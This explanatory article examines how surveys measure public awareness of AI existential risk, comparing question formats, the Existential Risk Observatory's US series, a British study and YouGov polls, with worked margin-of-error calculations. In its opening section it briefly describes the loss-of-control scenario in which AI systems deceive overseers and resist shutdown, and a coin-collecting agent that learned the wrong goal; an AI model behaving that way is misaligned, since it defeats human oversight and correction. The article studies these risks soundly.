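# Public awareness of existential risk from AI: how it is measured, how it has changed across countries, and what follows from it

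## What counts as being aware of AI existential risk

Public awareness of existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which ordinary people know of, and think of, the possibility that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Researchers measure it with surveys. The longest series comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns to inform the public about such risks. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and the share who name AI rose from 7% to 34% by August 2026. Other surveys ask whether people have heard of the risk, whether it worries them, how likely they think it is, or what governments should do about it. Press reports often treat the answers as interchangeable, which causes much of the confusion about what the public thinks.

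### The risk itself

The usual definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002): a risk that something will either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but not every extinction would qualify. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and that such a late extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Humanity could also survive but permanently lose its potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe two ways this could happen: a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over where civilisation is going, possibly in material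 comfort. Most surveys ask only about extinction, so a respondent who expects machines to take control but keep humans comfortable has no reason to mention AI.

The claim that AI could cause extinction usually comes in two versions. In the first, loss of control, AI systems become able to plan, deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, they pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and people can't stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, adds that people would also have to deploy such systems where they could do damage, for example with access to power grids or cloud computing. A system can end up with harmful goals without anyone designing it to be hostile. In one experiment described in the review, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.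 The worry is that a vastly more capable system could learn a similarly wrong lesson. The second version is misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of AI that helps someone create a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any in nature. Experts disagree sharply about both versions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the 2026 review that opinions on loss of control range from implausible to likely enough to matter.

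### Six questions that get mixed up

A pollster can ask people whether they have heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction. The share who say yes is *self-reported awareness*. It probably overstates true awareness, since people can easily say yes to something they haven't heard of. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about a political candidate Ipsos had invented, and another 6% "a fair amount". General awareness of AI is a different measure. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that 95% of US adults have heard at least a little about AI. That figure includes people who have heard only about uses such as chatbots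 and homework, so it doesn't show how many have heard the extinction claim.

*Unprompted awareness* is the share of respondents who name AI when an open question asks what could cause human extinction, which is a much harder test than recognizing the risk when prompted. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI in this way. In a 2023 poll by the polling company YouGov, about 17% picked AI from a list of threats. The list didn't produce higher figures for every threat, since climate change fell from 58% in the open question to 38% on the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but feel silly writing it down.

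*Prompted concern* is the share of people who say they are worried when a question names AI as a threat to human survival. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of US adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Earlier in the same survey, before any cause had been mentioned, only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Anyone concerned that a particular cause will end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending. The three-point gap could be chance, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and that 23-point gap cannot be chance. YouGov's explanation is that naming a cause increases the concern people express. A quarter of respondents were also at least somewhat concerned about extinction by alien invasion, which suggests that people who answer "somewhat concerned" may not be very worried.

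*Perceived likelihood* is how likely a respondent thinks AI is to cause human extinction, expressed as a percentage or on a verbal scale. It can differ a lot from concern. In the YouGov survey, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but 42% were concerned about one. Likelihood answers also depend heavily on the response format. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a write-up of polling by the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports that about 66% of the US public chose "not at all likely" on a verbal scale. When the pollsters then asked for a percentage chance by 2100, the median answer was around 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The gap probably arises because many people have no number in mind and produce one when asked, rather than because opinion changed that much between the two surveys.

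*Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks among a person's concerns. Unprompted awareness partly captures the first, since it depends on what occurs to people on the spot. Pollsters measure the second by asking about priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by the magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, because voters who rank the cost of living and healthcare above AI may still care about extinction. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two, then only about 2% do both, and most of the 6% who rank AI highly must have something other than extinction in mind.

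The last question is what people want done. *Mandatory regulation* means rules that AI developers must follow by law, including a government-imposed pause. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without breaking the law. Many poll questions don't distinguish clearly between the two. YouGov asked whether people would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" without specifying who would do the pausing, and 57% said yes. The open letter behind the question had called on researchers to pause voluntarily. A British poll listed on PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* page asked more clearly about mandatory rules, and 83% said that governments should require AI companies to prove their models safe before release. People can also want regulation without being very worried about AI. In a 2023 US survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% wanted AI regulated in the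 way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life.

### Five invented respondents

Suppose a pollster puts all six questions to five people.

The Existential Risk Observatory asks respondents for three possible causes of extinction and counts them as aware of AI risk if they list AI. Someone who has read the argument for AI extinction closely, thinks it is wrong, and lists nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid would therefore count as unaware. A reader raised this objection under the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and the reply was that it hardly matters, because few people have three other serious extinction worries. That reply looks weak given the British data, in which Elsey and Moss found that respondents overwhelmingly filled all three slots, most often with climate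 change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

Ben has never come across the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, but he has seen *The Terminator*, and he writes "robots". The Observatory counts "robots" as AI, so it counts him as aware. There are some people like Ben, since Yam said that a notable share of the written answers to a Pew question about AI's risks mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Ben doesn't worry about AI wiping out humanity, but if someone asked whether he had heard that it could, he would say he had, in the film.

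Someone who has never thought about whether AI could end the human race may still tell a pollster that they are "very" concerned about it, because it sounds dreadful. They might have chosen "don't know" if they could, but Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the questions in a large database of AI surveys offer that option.

Daniel accepts the argument that AI could cause human extinction, worries about it and wants a law to address it, but he votes on housing and wages. Elena has heard the argument and doesn't believe it. AI is still her top political issue, and she wants strict laws on it, because she is a translator and is losing clients to it.

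| | Has heard the claim | Names AI unprompted | Concerned when asked | Thinks it likely | Top political issue | Wants binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Carla | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Daniel | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Elena | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Share | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

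A newspaper could truthfully report that 80% of this public is aware of the risk, or that 40% is, depending on what it counts as awareness. Two measures can also give the same percentage but count different people. Two of the five name AI and two are concerned about it, but only Daniel is in both groups.

### How far to trust a percentage

The most reliable way to learn what a population thinks is to survey a *random sample*, in which every member has a known chance of selection. Because this is slow and expensive, most surveys on AI instead use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for money. Both the Observatory and Elsey and Moss recruit through a panel called Prolific, and YouGov runs its own. Of the 112 AI opinion studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used random samples and 43% used online samples with no correction.

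The usual correction is *weighting*, or counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and vote. If graduates make up 60% of a panel but 40% of the country, the pollster counts each graduate as two thirds of a person and everyone else as one and a half. If 40% of the graduates and 20% of the others name AI, the raw figure is 32% and the weighted figure is 28%.

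Weighting corrects a sample only for the traits the pollster weights on. People who answer online surveys for money may well use AI more than their neighbours of the same age and education. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. A panel with too many AI users would exaggerate concern even after weighting by age and education. Dreksler and colleagues also cite a Pew finding that 4% to 7% of respondents from online opt-in sources give bogus answers, which tend to be positive. These respondents inflate the share answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question, but they distort open questions less, because respondents have to type "AI" themselves.

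Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by some amount, through the luck of who happens to be in it. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The Observatory's latest figure is 34% of 300 people. Here p(1 − p) is 0.34 × 0.66, or 0.224. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives 0.027, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.054, so the margin is a little over 5 percentage points and the range runs from about 29% to 39%. The "95%" means that if someone drew many random samples and worked out a range from each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. Because the margin depends on the square root of *n*, halving it takes four times as many people. Subgroups have wider margins, and for 100 of those 300 respondents the margin would be about 9 points.

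The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for a skewed panel, a leading question or inattentive respondents, so the real uncertainty for an opt-in sample is larger by an amount that nobody can calculate. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that the 34% is not very meaningful on its own. Comparisons over time are more reliable, as long as the question and the panel stay the same and their biases stay roughly constant.

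### Who asks, and why

Universities produce most of the published surveys on AI in general. In the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 174 of the 189 public opinion studies came from academic publications. But much of the evidence on extinction in particular comes from pollsters, magazines and organisations that work on the risk. Academics want publishable results, commercial pollsters depend partly on attention, and magazines depend partly on subscribers. The magazine The Argument, for example, gives the full breakdown of its poll only to paying subscribers.

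Organisations that work on AI risk have a more direct stake. The Observatory exists to raise awareness and argues that higher awareness makes regulation more likely, so when it reports a rise in awareness, it is also reporting its own success. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, chooses which polls go on its page. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI among the world's most pressing problems, titled its account of YouGov's results *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. In its own write-up, YouGov noted that AI came fifth of nine threats. Surveys of experts draw the same suspicion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in a poll of AI researchers, and discussed effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

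The Observatory's stake in the result doesn't make its figures wrong, and it publishes the exact wording of its question and offers its data to anyone who asks. Advocates also differ in the results they want. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public for AI governance, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. That finding suits the paper's case for talking about jobs and children instead.

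## How an open question becomes an awareness figure

The 34% figure for August 2026 represents about 102 of 300 respondents. All 300 were adults living in the United States and fluent in English, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026). Turning their typed answers into a statement about "the US public" takes several decisions, most of which can change the result.

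### The question and the coding rule

The Observatory asks people to name "three events, in order of probability", that could "potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". A mention of AI counts in any of the three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't.

The rule therefore counts someone who writes "asteroid, plague, robots" as aware, but not someone who writes "war, famine, technology", even if they meant AI. It also counts someone who writes "computers", who may be thinking of a cyberattack on the power grid. People who write "AI" count whatever they mean by it. Some may mean machines that escape human control, and others mass unemployment that ends in war.

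The awareness series began as a by-product of experiments on news coverage. Otto Barten (2023) described the first experiment in *Paper Summary*. His colleague Alexia Georgiadis had written it up for the Observatory, which he runs. Ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people answered the question, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and answered again. Participants who moved AI up their list of three answers afterwards counted as having become more aware. The awareness figure ignores the order of the answers and uses only those given before the article or video.

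The second round, in April 2023, used the same method with seven groups of 50 Americans. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023), 12.3% of these 350 people, or about 43, named AI when first asked. In every group, at least 80% said they knew ChatGPT. Most people who knew ChatGPT evidently didn't think of AI when asked about extinction.

The Observatory also asked participants for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, which it could have used as its measure instead. In the first experiment, the average answer before the article or video was 13.5%, although more than nine in ten participants hadn't named AI a moment earlier. Barten thinks that many people give a number, sometimes a high one, without seeing any existential risk from AI. A person could give AI 13% and still think three other causes likelier, so the two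 results don't strictly contradict each other. But an average of 13.5% from a group that mostly didn't think of AI is hard to take literally, so Barten is probably right to prefer the open question. He adds that both measures usually moved in the same direction over time.

### The British study

Rethink Priorities turned down a request to include an open question about the causes of human extinction in its large Pulse survey, because typed answers take respondents too long. Instead, Elsey and Moss ran a short separate survey of adults in Great Britain from 31 July to 2 August 2024. They asked participants to name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". Prolific applied quotas for age, sex and ethnicity, and participants were paid £0.30 for about two minutes' work. Participants learned the topic only after opening the survey, so people with a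 special interest in extinction had no extra reason to sign up.

Of the 1,496 people who began the survey, Elsey and Moss excluded 4 who failed an attention check, 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, and 5 who typed nonsense or nothing, leaving 1,452. They then weighted the sample by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. They used raking, which adjusts the weights one trait at a time, repeatedly, until the sample matches the population on all of them.

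Elsey and Moss sorted more than 4,000 typed answers into 18 categories of risk, plus one for other answers and one for gibberish. They gave each distinct answer to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which picked a category and rated how well the answer fitted it. In a second pass, the model received the answer with the chosen category and its definition, and confirmed or disputed the choice. A human coder then reviewed all the answers, sorted by category and by the model's ratings so that doubtful cases were easy to spot. Elsey and Moss thought the model's sorting was very good, but considered the human check necessary because they hadn't formally tested the model's accuracy.

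Besides the 58% for climate change and the 9% for AI, they estimated that 42% of British adults would name nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids and other cosmic events, and 10% natural disasters. Some of these figures depend on how the categories are divided. Many people wrote "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons, and when the researchers merged war with weapons of mass destruction, the combined share was 75%, higher than the share for climate change. AI has fewer closely related categories. The main one is technology in general, which the researchers kept separate, much as the Observatory does.

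Elsey and Moss also compared which groups named which risks. Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. They may also name AI slightly more often than women, though the data were compatible with no difference. Older people were slightly less likely to name climate change. The odds were about a quarter lower for someone 20 years older, which would reduce a 58% chance of naming it to 51%. More educated people named nuclear weapons more often, but were not clearly more or less likely to name AI. Respondents from non-Asian ethnic minorities were less likely than white respondents to name climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, but may have been more likely to name AI.

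The oddest result was that voters for Reform, a right-wing populist party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto raised no concerns about it. Elsey and Moss had no ready explanation and urged caution, because about 130 people in the whole sample named AI and the group for each party was small. Reform voters were also much less likely to name climate change, and Elsey and Moss guessed that this left more of them with a free answer for something less obvious.

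### Three slots

If that guess is right, it applies well beyond Reform voters. Each person gives only three answers, so each answer leaves less room for others. Suppose 18% of people seriously believe that AI could end humanity, each of them has six such dangers in mind, including AI, and each writes down three of the six at random. Only 9% would then name AI, so the survey would miss half of those who believe in the risk.

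The limit also affects comparisons over time. If fewer people name pandemics, more have room to name AI, so the figure for AI can rise even if nobody has learned anything about it. The Observatory's series starts in December 2022, less than three years after the outbreak of Covid-19 and in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, so other dangers may have taken up more of the three answers than usual. This can hardly explain most of the later rise, since other dangers haven't gone away, but the Observatory could check by publishing what else people named in each wave.

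The British data are weaker evidence than they seem against Barten's reply that few people have three other serious extinction worries. Of the 1,452 respondents, 1,302 (90%) named exactly three different kinds of risk, but the survey had asked them for three. Some third answers were surely filler from people who would otherwise have stopped at one or two, and a person who takes AI seriously would presumably name it before resorting to filler. If the Observatory also asked how seriously people took each of their three answers, it could see how often they had left out AI in favour of a serious worry and how often in favour of filler.

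### Careless, embarrassed and unusual respondents

The Observatory admits that some participants don't take its questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. Careless answers to an open question mostly lower the awareness figure. If a tenth of the sample types rubbish and counts as unaware, a true share of 20% comes out as 18%. However, respondents in a hurry can also paste the question into a chatbot, which would raise the figure because a chatbot's list of extinction risks is very likely to include AI. Neither Elsey and Moss nor the Observatory's posts describe a check for this. Far more people use chatbots now than in 2022, so the effect would be largest in the recent waves and could make awareness appear to grow faster than it has.

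Elsey and Moss suggested that some people think of AI but feel silly writing it down. If so, embarrassment also lowers the figure, and part of any rise over time may come from people who already believed in the danger and no longer mind saying so. That would be a real and arguably important change in public opinion, but not a change in how many people know of the risk.

In a May 2023 comment on *Paper Summary*, Peter Wildeford warned Barten against drawing conclusions from Prolific data without reweighting them. He wrote that the platform's unweighted participants are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Biden's actual share of the two-candidate vote in 2020 was about 52%.

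A lopsided panel distorts a result only if the groups it over-represents answer differently. In the British study, people with more education were no more likely to name AI, and voters on the left were more likely to name climate change, which takes up one of their answers. An excess of liberal graduates might therefore have little effect on the AI figure, or even lower it slightly. This somewhat eases the concern about the Observatory's panel, but the evidence comes from one country in one summer, and American liberals may differ from British ones. The evidence also doesn't cover traits that nobody weights for, such as heavy use of AI.

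### Heard of it, or believe it?

Some readers complained, more basically, that the Observatory doesn't measure awareness at all. Under the copy of *Paper Summary* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader argued that the public already knows about the danger, if not by that name. In this reader's view, most people have some idea that robots could become sentient and take over the world, but they treat it as science fiction or hope to be dead by then. The reader thought they hadn't heard that serious people are working on the problem, and proposed measuring success by asking whether society should fund research to make AI systems safer.

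Barten replied that more than 90% of participants hadn't mentioned AI, robots or anything similar. He argued that if people really knew of the danger, a robot takeover would show up in their top three. He concluded that people either find such a takeover unlikely or expect it more than 100 years from now. The reader was surprised because they had assumed that most people had at least seen *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and dismissed them.

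This exchange undermines the Observatory's terminology more than Barten seems to have noticed. Someone who finds a robot takeover unlikely, or expects one in 300 years, has heard of the idea. So on Barten's own account, many of the people he counts as unaware know about the risk but don't believe in it, or at least not for this century. The open question measures something narrower than awareness in the ordinary sense. To be counted as aware, a person must know of the idea, find it at least somewhat plausible within 100 years, think of it on the spot and rank it among the top three dangers.

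Readers questioned the last of these conditions when the Existential Risk Observatory announced its 24% figure. One pointed out that people who rank AI in the top three can hold very different beliefs about how likely extinction is. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly safe still has to rank something first, and someone who expects catastrophe may rank AI fourth. Barten accepted this but doubted it would significantly affect the results. He was open to better methods and considered his own fair.

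Another reader thought the Observatory was failing to recognise its own success. If a quarter of Americans put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, this reader wrote, the job of raising awareness is nearly done. The reader has a point. Even a fully informed public might not get near 100% on this measure, because many informed people think that extinction from AI is unlikely or that nuclear war is a likelier cause. Nobody knows how high the figure could go. A result of 34% therefore doesn't mean that the other 66% haven't heard of the risk.

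### Nineteen per cent or nine?

In 2024 two organisations used nearly the same question on the same panel in the UK, and one got about twice the figure of the other. PauseAI lists the Observatory's UK result as 19%, next to the 15% that the Observatory measured in the US in April. Elsey and Moss's UK result, from the start of August, was 9%.

Chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. The margin of error for 9% of 1,452 people is about 1.5 percentage points either way. PauseAI doesn't give the size of the Observatory's British sample, but if it was 300, as in the American surveys, the margin around 19% is about 4.4 points. The two ranges would then be roughly 7.5% to 10.5% and 14.6% to 23.4%, about four points apart. Chance alone would be a plausible explanation only if the Observatory's sample was about 60 people or fewer.

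Weighting by education can't explain the gap between 19% and 9% either. The Observatory describes no weighting in its posts, so suppose its British sample was unweighted and 60% of it were graduates, compared with 40% of the country. Even in the extreme case where everyone who named AI was a graduate, 32% of graduates would have named it, and weighting would lower the overall figure from 19% to about 13%, still well above 9%. Elsey and Moss found no clear link between education and naming AI, which would make the correction close to zero. Weighting by vote might lower the figure a little, but given what they found about Reform voters, it could just as easily raise it.

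The coding rules differ in that the Observatory counts "computers", while Elsey and Moss counted only robots and AI and would probably have put "computers" in their category for technology in general. For this to explain the gap, one Briton in ten would have had to write "computers" rather than "AI" or "robots" in the second year after ChatGPT's release, which seems unlikely. The Observatory's coders may also have been lenient with vaguer answers, such as "machines" or "advanced technology", but the Observatory explicitly excludes "technology", and it seems doubtful that leniency alone could double the figure.

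Wording might have a larger effect. If the Observatory put its usual question to the British, it asked what could "potentially" cause extinction, whereas Elsey and Moss asked what was *most likely* to. A respondent who thinks extinction from AI is possible but improbable has more reason to mention it to the Observatory. But the Observatory also tells people to rank causes by probability, which steers them towards the most likely ones, and it asks for "events", a word that suits an asteroid strike better than AI. The net effect of these differences is unclear.

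For timing to explain the difference, British awareness would have had to halve between spring and late summer. No obvious event in those months accounts for such a drop, and the Observatory's American figure was higher in every later wave.

The remaining possible explanations are how each organisation recruited its participants and what those participants saw before the question. If a survey's title or introduction mentions AI, more people will name AI, and some will have signed up because the topic interests them. Elsey and Moss guarded against both. If the Observatory's British participants saw any mention of AI beforehand, that could easily produce a gap of this size, so it is the first thing worth checking. A sample recruited without quotas might also have been younger or more technical, or several small causes could have combined to produce the gap.

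Of the two figures, 9% is the more trustworthy estimate for Britain in 2024. Elsey and Moss weighted a large sample and published their categories, exclusions and recruitment method, so readers can see how they reached it. They described their result as similar to the Observatory's, but they were comparing it with the 7% and 11% that the Observatory had found among Americans and the Dutch in December 2022. By the summer of 2024 those figures were more than a year and a half old, and the Observatory's newer figures were much higher and did not agree with the 9%.

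The discrepancy shows that two apparently careful surveys on the same platform can differ by a factor of two for unidentified reasons. It doesn't show that the American figures are also twice too high, but it is a further reason to trust the Observatory's series only for its direction. Even the direction is in some doubt, because the early waves were part of media experiments, and the Observatory may have recruited people for those differently.

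### When people choose from a list

YouGov (2023) asked Britons to choose up to three causes of extinction from a list, and 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", up from 7% in February 2022. The five threats chosen most often from the list compare with answers to the open question as follows.

| Cause of extinction | Open question, 2024 | Choice from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
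| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most of the percentages are lower in the list column. Elsey and Moss suggest this is because nearly all their respondents gave three answers, whereas most of YouGov's, judging by YouGov's totals, chose only two. With fewer choices per person, each threat should get a smaller share. Nuclear war is probably only an apparent exception, because people who would have typed "war" or "World War Three" in an open box have to tick "nuclear war" when it is the nearest item on a list.

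AI is then the only threat in the table that people really do name more often when they see it on a list, and the difference is larger than in the raw figures. AI made up about 3% of all answers to the open question. If people ticked two threats each on average, it made up between 8% and 9% of all ticks on the list.

Embarrassment or not thinking of AI may explain part of the gap, and the news may explain some of it too. YouGov's poll appeared just after the heads of leading AI companies signed a public warning about extinction, while the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was trying to reassure the country. The open question came more than a year later. If fewer people had AI on their minds by then, even an identical list would have produced less than 17%. To separate the effect of the question format from the effect of timing, a pollster would have to survey one sample on the same day, giving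 a random half the list and the other half the empty boxes.

Giving people a list of answers can also create the opinions a survey records, much as naming a cause increases the concern people express. An open question is better for measuring what people already think, while a list is better for measuring what they are willing to believe. A list also takes much less work to analyse, since nobody has to read thousands of typed answers.

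YouGov also asked the British what first came to mind about AI. 17% thought of an apocalypse, and 52% thought of everyday consequences such as the effect on jobs and society. The match with the earlier 17%, who thought of AI when asked about doom, is a coincidence, and the two groups needn't be the same people.

### The question hardly anyone asks

It is very hard to find polls that ask people directly whether they have heard that AI could cause human extinction. Pollsters ask whether people have heard of AI or ChatGPT, and then usually ask next whether they agree that the danger is serious.

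One popular version uses the one-sentence warning that the company heads signed in May 2023. It was published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. We can't tell from either result how many respondents had come across the claim before, because the statement itself tells them about the risk, and someone who first hears of it in the survey can still agree. The Harvard students were presumably at least as likely as the average voter to have heard the argument, yet a much smaller share of them agreed.

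A direct question would need a safeguard against people who say yes to everything. A pollster could ask about several claims and include one that nobody has made, as Ipsos did with its invented politician. If 60% said they had heard that AI could cause human extinction and 15% said they had heard the invented claim, the true figure would probably be closer to 50% than to 60%. Asking the direct and open questions in the same survey would also show how many of the people now counted as unaware have heard the argument but gave a different answer to the open question.

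## Awareness in the United States from 2022 to 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory has put its open question to Americans five times, each time through Prolific.

| Wave | Sample | Named AI | People (approx.) | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 350 | 6.9% | 24 | ±2.6 |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12.3% | 43 | ±3.4 |
| April 2024 | 300 | 15% | 45 | ±4.0 |
| December 2025 | 300 | 24% | 72 | ±4.8 |
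| August 2026 | 300 | 34% | 102 | ±5.4 |

The first sample size is inferred, because the December 2022 experiment included both American and Dutch groups. The Observatory's report on the second round lists seven English-language items from the first, so presumably seven of the ten groups of 50 were American, or 350 people. This is consistent with the reported 6.9%, which is 24 out of 350 but can't be produced by any whole number of people out of 300 or 500. The posts on the last two waves give a sample of 300, and the table's figure for April 2024 is assumed to be the same. The latest post doesn't give the survey dates, but the post was online by 19 August 2026, and the Observatory doesn't appear to have published another wave since.

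The report on the second wave also contains an arithmetic error that makes the first rise look much bigger than it was. It describes the increase from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the share grew by 78%. Growth of 178% would have brought the share to about 19%, and it was still only 15% a year later.

### Which rises are larger than chance

Two samples of a few hundred people will usually give different results even if nobody has changed their mind. The *standard error* of a difference is the typical size of the gap that sampling luck alone produces. For shares *p₁* and *p₂* in samples of *n₁* and *n₂* people, it is

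√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors as larger than chance, because random sampling produces gaps that big less than 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

For the rise from 12.3% to 15%, the first term is 0.123 × 0.877 / 350, or 0.00031, and the second is 0.15 × 0.85 / 300, or 0.00043. The square root of their sum is 0.027, so the standard error is 2.7 points. The rise is also 2.7 points, and chance alone could easily produce a rise of this size. The same calculation for all four intervals gives the following results.

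| Interval | Months | Rise, in points | Standard error | Rise ÷ standard error | Probability of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 to Apr 2023 | 4 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1 in 70 |
| Apr 2023 to Apr 2024 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1 in 3 |
| Apr 2024 to Dec 2025 | 20 | 9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 in 200 |
| Dec 2025 to Aug 2026 | 8 | 10 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1 in 150 |

Three of the four rises pass the usual 5% test. With four tests, though, the chance that at least one rise passes by luck is higher than 5%. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 1.25%. The last two rises still pass, and the first narrowly fails.

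The rise from 12.3% in April 2023 to 15% in April 2024 is not statistically significant either way, but awareness may still have changed that year. Samples of 300 are too small to detect a rise of that size, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly three points to a rise of eight. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about AI on 14 April 2023, the same month as the Observatory's second wave. With samples that large in both years, the Observatory's measured rise would have been about 2.7 standard errors, before any allowance for weighting.

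Awareness rose by 27 points over the whole series, with a standard error of about 3, so sampling error can't explain the rise. In that respect, the data support Otto Barten's December 2025 claim that awareness was "robustly rising".

### Is the curve steepening?

According to the August 2026 post, awareness seems to be rising faster than in the previous two years, and perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. The post's title says that the curve "is steepening", but the text calls this idea somewhat speculative and says there are too few data points to be sure.

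Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025, or 0.45 points a month, and by 10 points in the 8 months after, or 1.25 points a month. The pace therefore increased by 0.8 points a month. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares in April 2024, December 2025 and August 2026, the change in pace is

(c − b)/8 − (b − a)/20

The December 2025 figure, *b*, appears in both halves. If that sample happened to contain too few people who think of AI, the earlier rise came out too slow and the later one too fast, so a single unlucky sample could create a bend in the curve. The standard error has to count it twice:

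√(a(1 − a)/(300 × 20²) + b(1 − b)/300 × (1/8 + 1/20)² + c(1 − c)/(300 × 8²))

This is about 0.56 points a month. The change in pace is 1.4 standard errors. If the pace were constant, chance would produce a change at least this large about one time in seven. The 95% range runs from a slowdown of 0.3 points a month to a speed-up of 1.9. Acceleration is plausible, but the series doesn't establish it.

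A straight line from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in August 2026 passes through 28.6% in December 2025. The Observatory measured 24% that month, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the true figure could just about have been on the line. One straight line also fits the whole series tolerably well. If awareness had started at 7.7% in December 2022 and risen by 0.53 points a month, the five waves would have given 7.7%, 9.8%, 16.2%, 26.8% and 31%. Every actual result is within its margin of error of those numbers.

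The comparison with the months after ChatGPT's launch is weaker still. Awareness rose by about 1.4 points a month then and 1.25 in 2026, but each estimate has a standard error of around half a point, so the true rates could easily be equal or quite different.

One more survey wave could show whether the pace has increased. If the Observatory surveyed another 300 people in April 2027 and 44% named AI, the pace since December 2025 would still be 1.25 points a month, but measured over 16 months instead of 8. The standard error of the change in pace would fall to about 0.35, and the acceleration would pass the test.

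### What the tests leave out

All of these calculations assume random samples, which Prolific doesn't supply. A bias that adds the same number of points to every wave doesn't distort the tests, because it cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. But a bias that multiplies the results would distort the size of the rise. If people on the panel named AI twice as often as the country does, the true rise would be from about 3.5% to 17%, which is still fivefold but only 13.5 points instead of 27.

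A bias that changes over time is a bigger problem, and even a small change would matter. The 95% range for the latest rise is 2.8 to 17.2 points, so if something about the panel or the recruitment pushed the August 2026 figure up by three points compared with December 2025, the remaining rise would be indistinguishable from chance. The same is true of the rise before it. Three points is not a lot, given that two organisations using the same panel in Britain got results ten points apart. One organisation repeating its own question should get more consistent results, but nobody has measured how consistent. Heavier use of AI among panel members or chatbot-written answers could cause a three-point shift, but neither could plausibly produce the whole 27 points.

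The first two waves were parts of media experiments. Each wave had seven surveys, and the posts don't mention a rule against taking more than one. Anyone on Prolific who took a second survey in the same wave would already have seen a news item about AI risk, and so would have been much more likely to name AI. Repeat participants would have made the early figures too high, so the true rise since then would be slightly larger than it looks.

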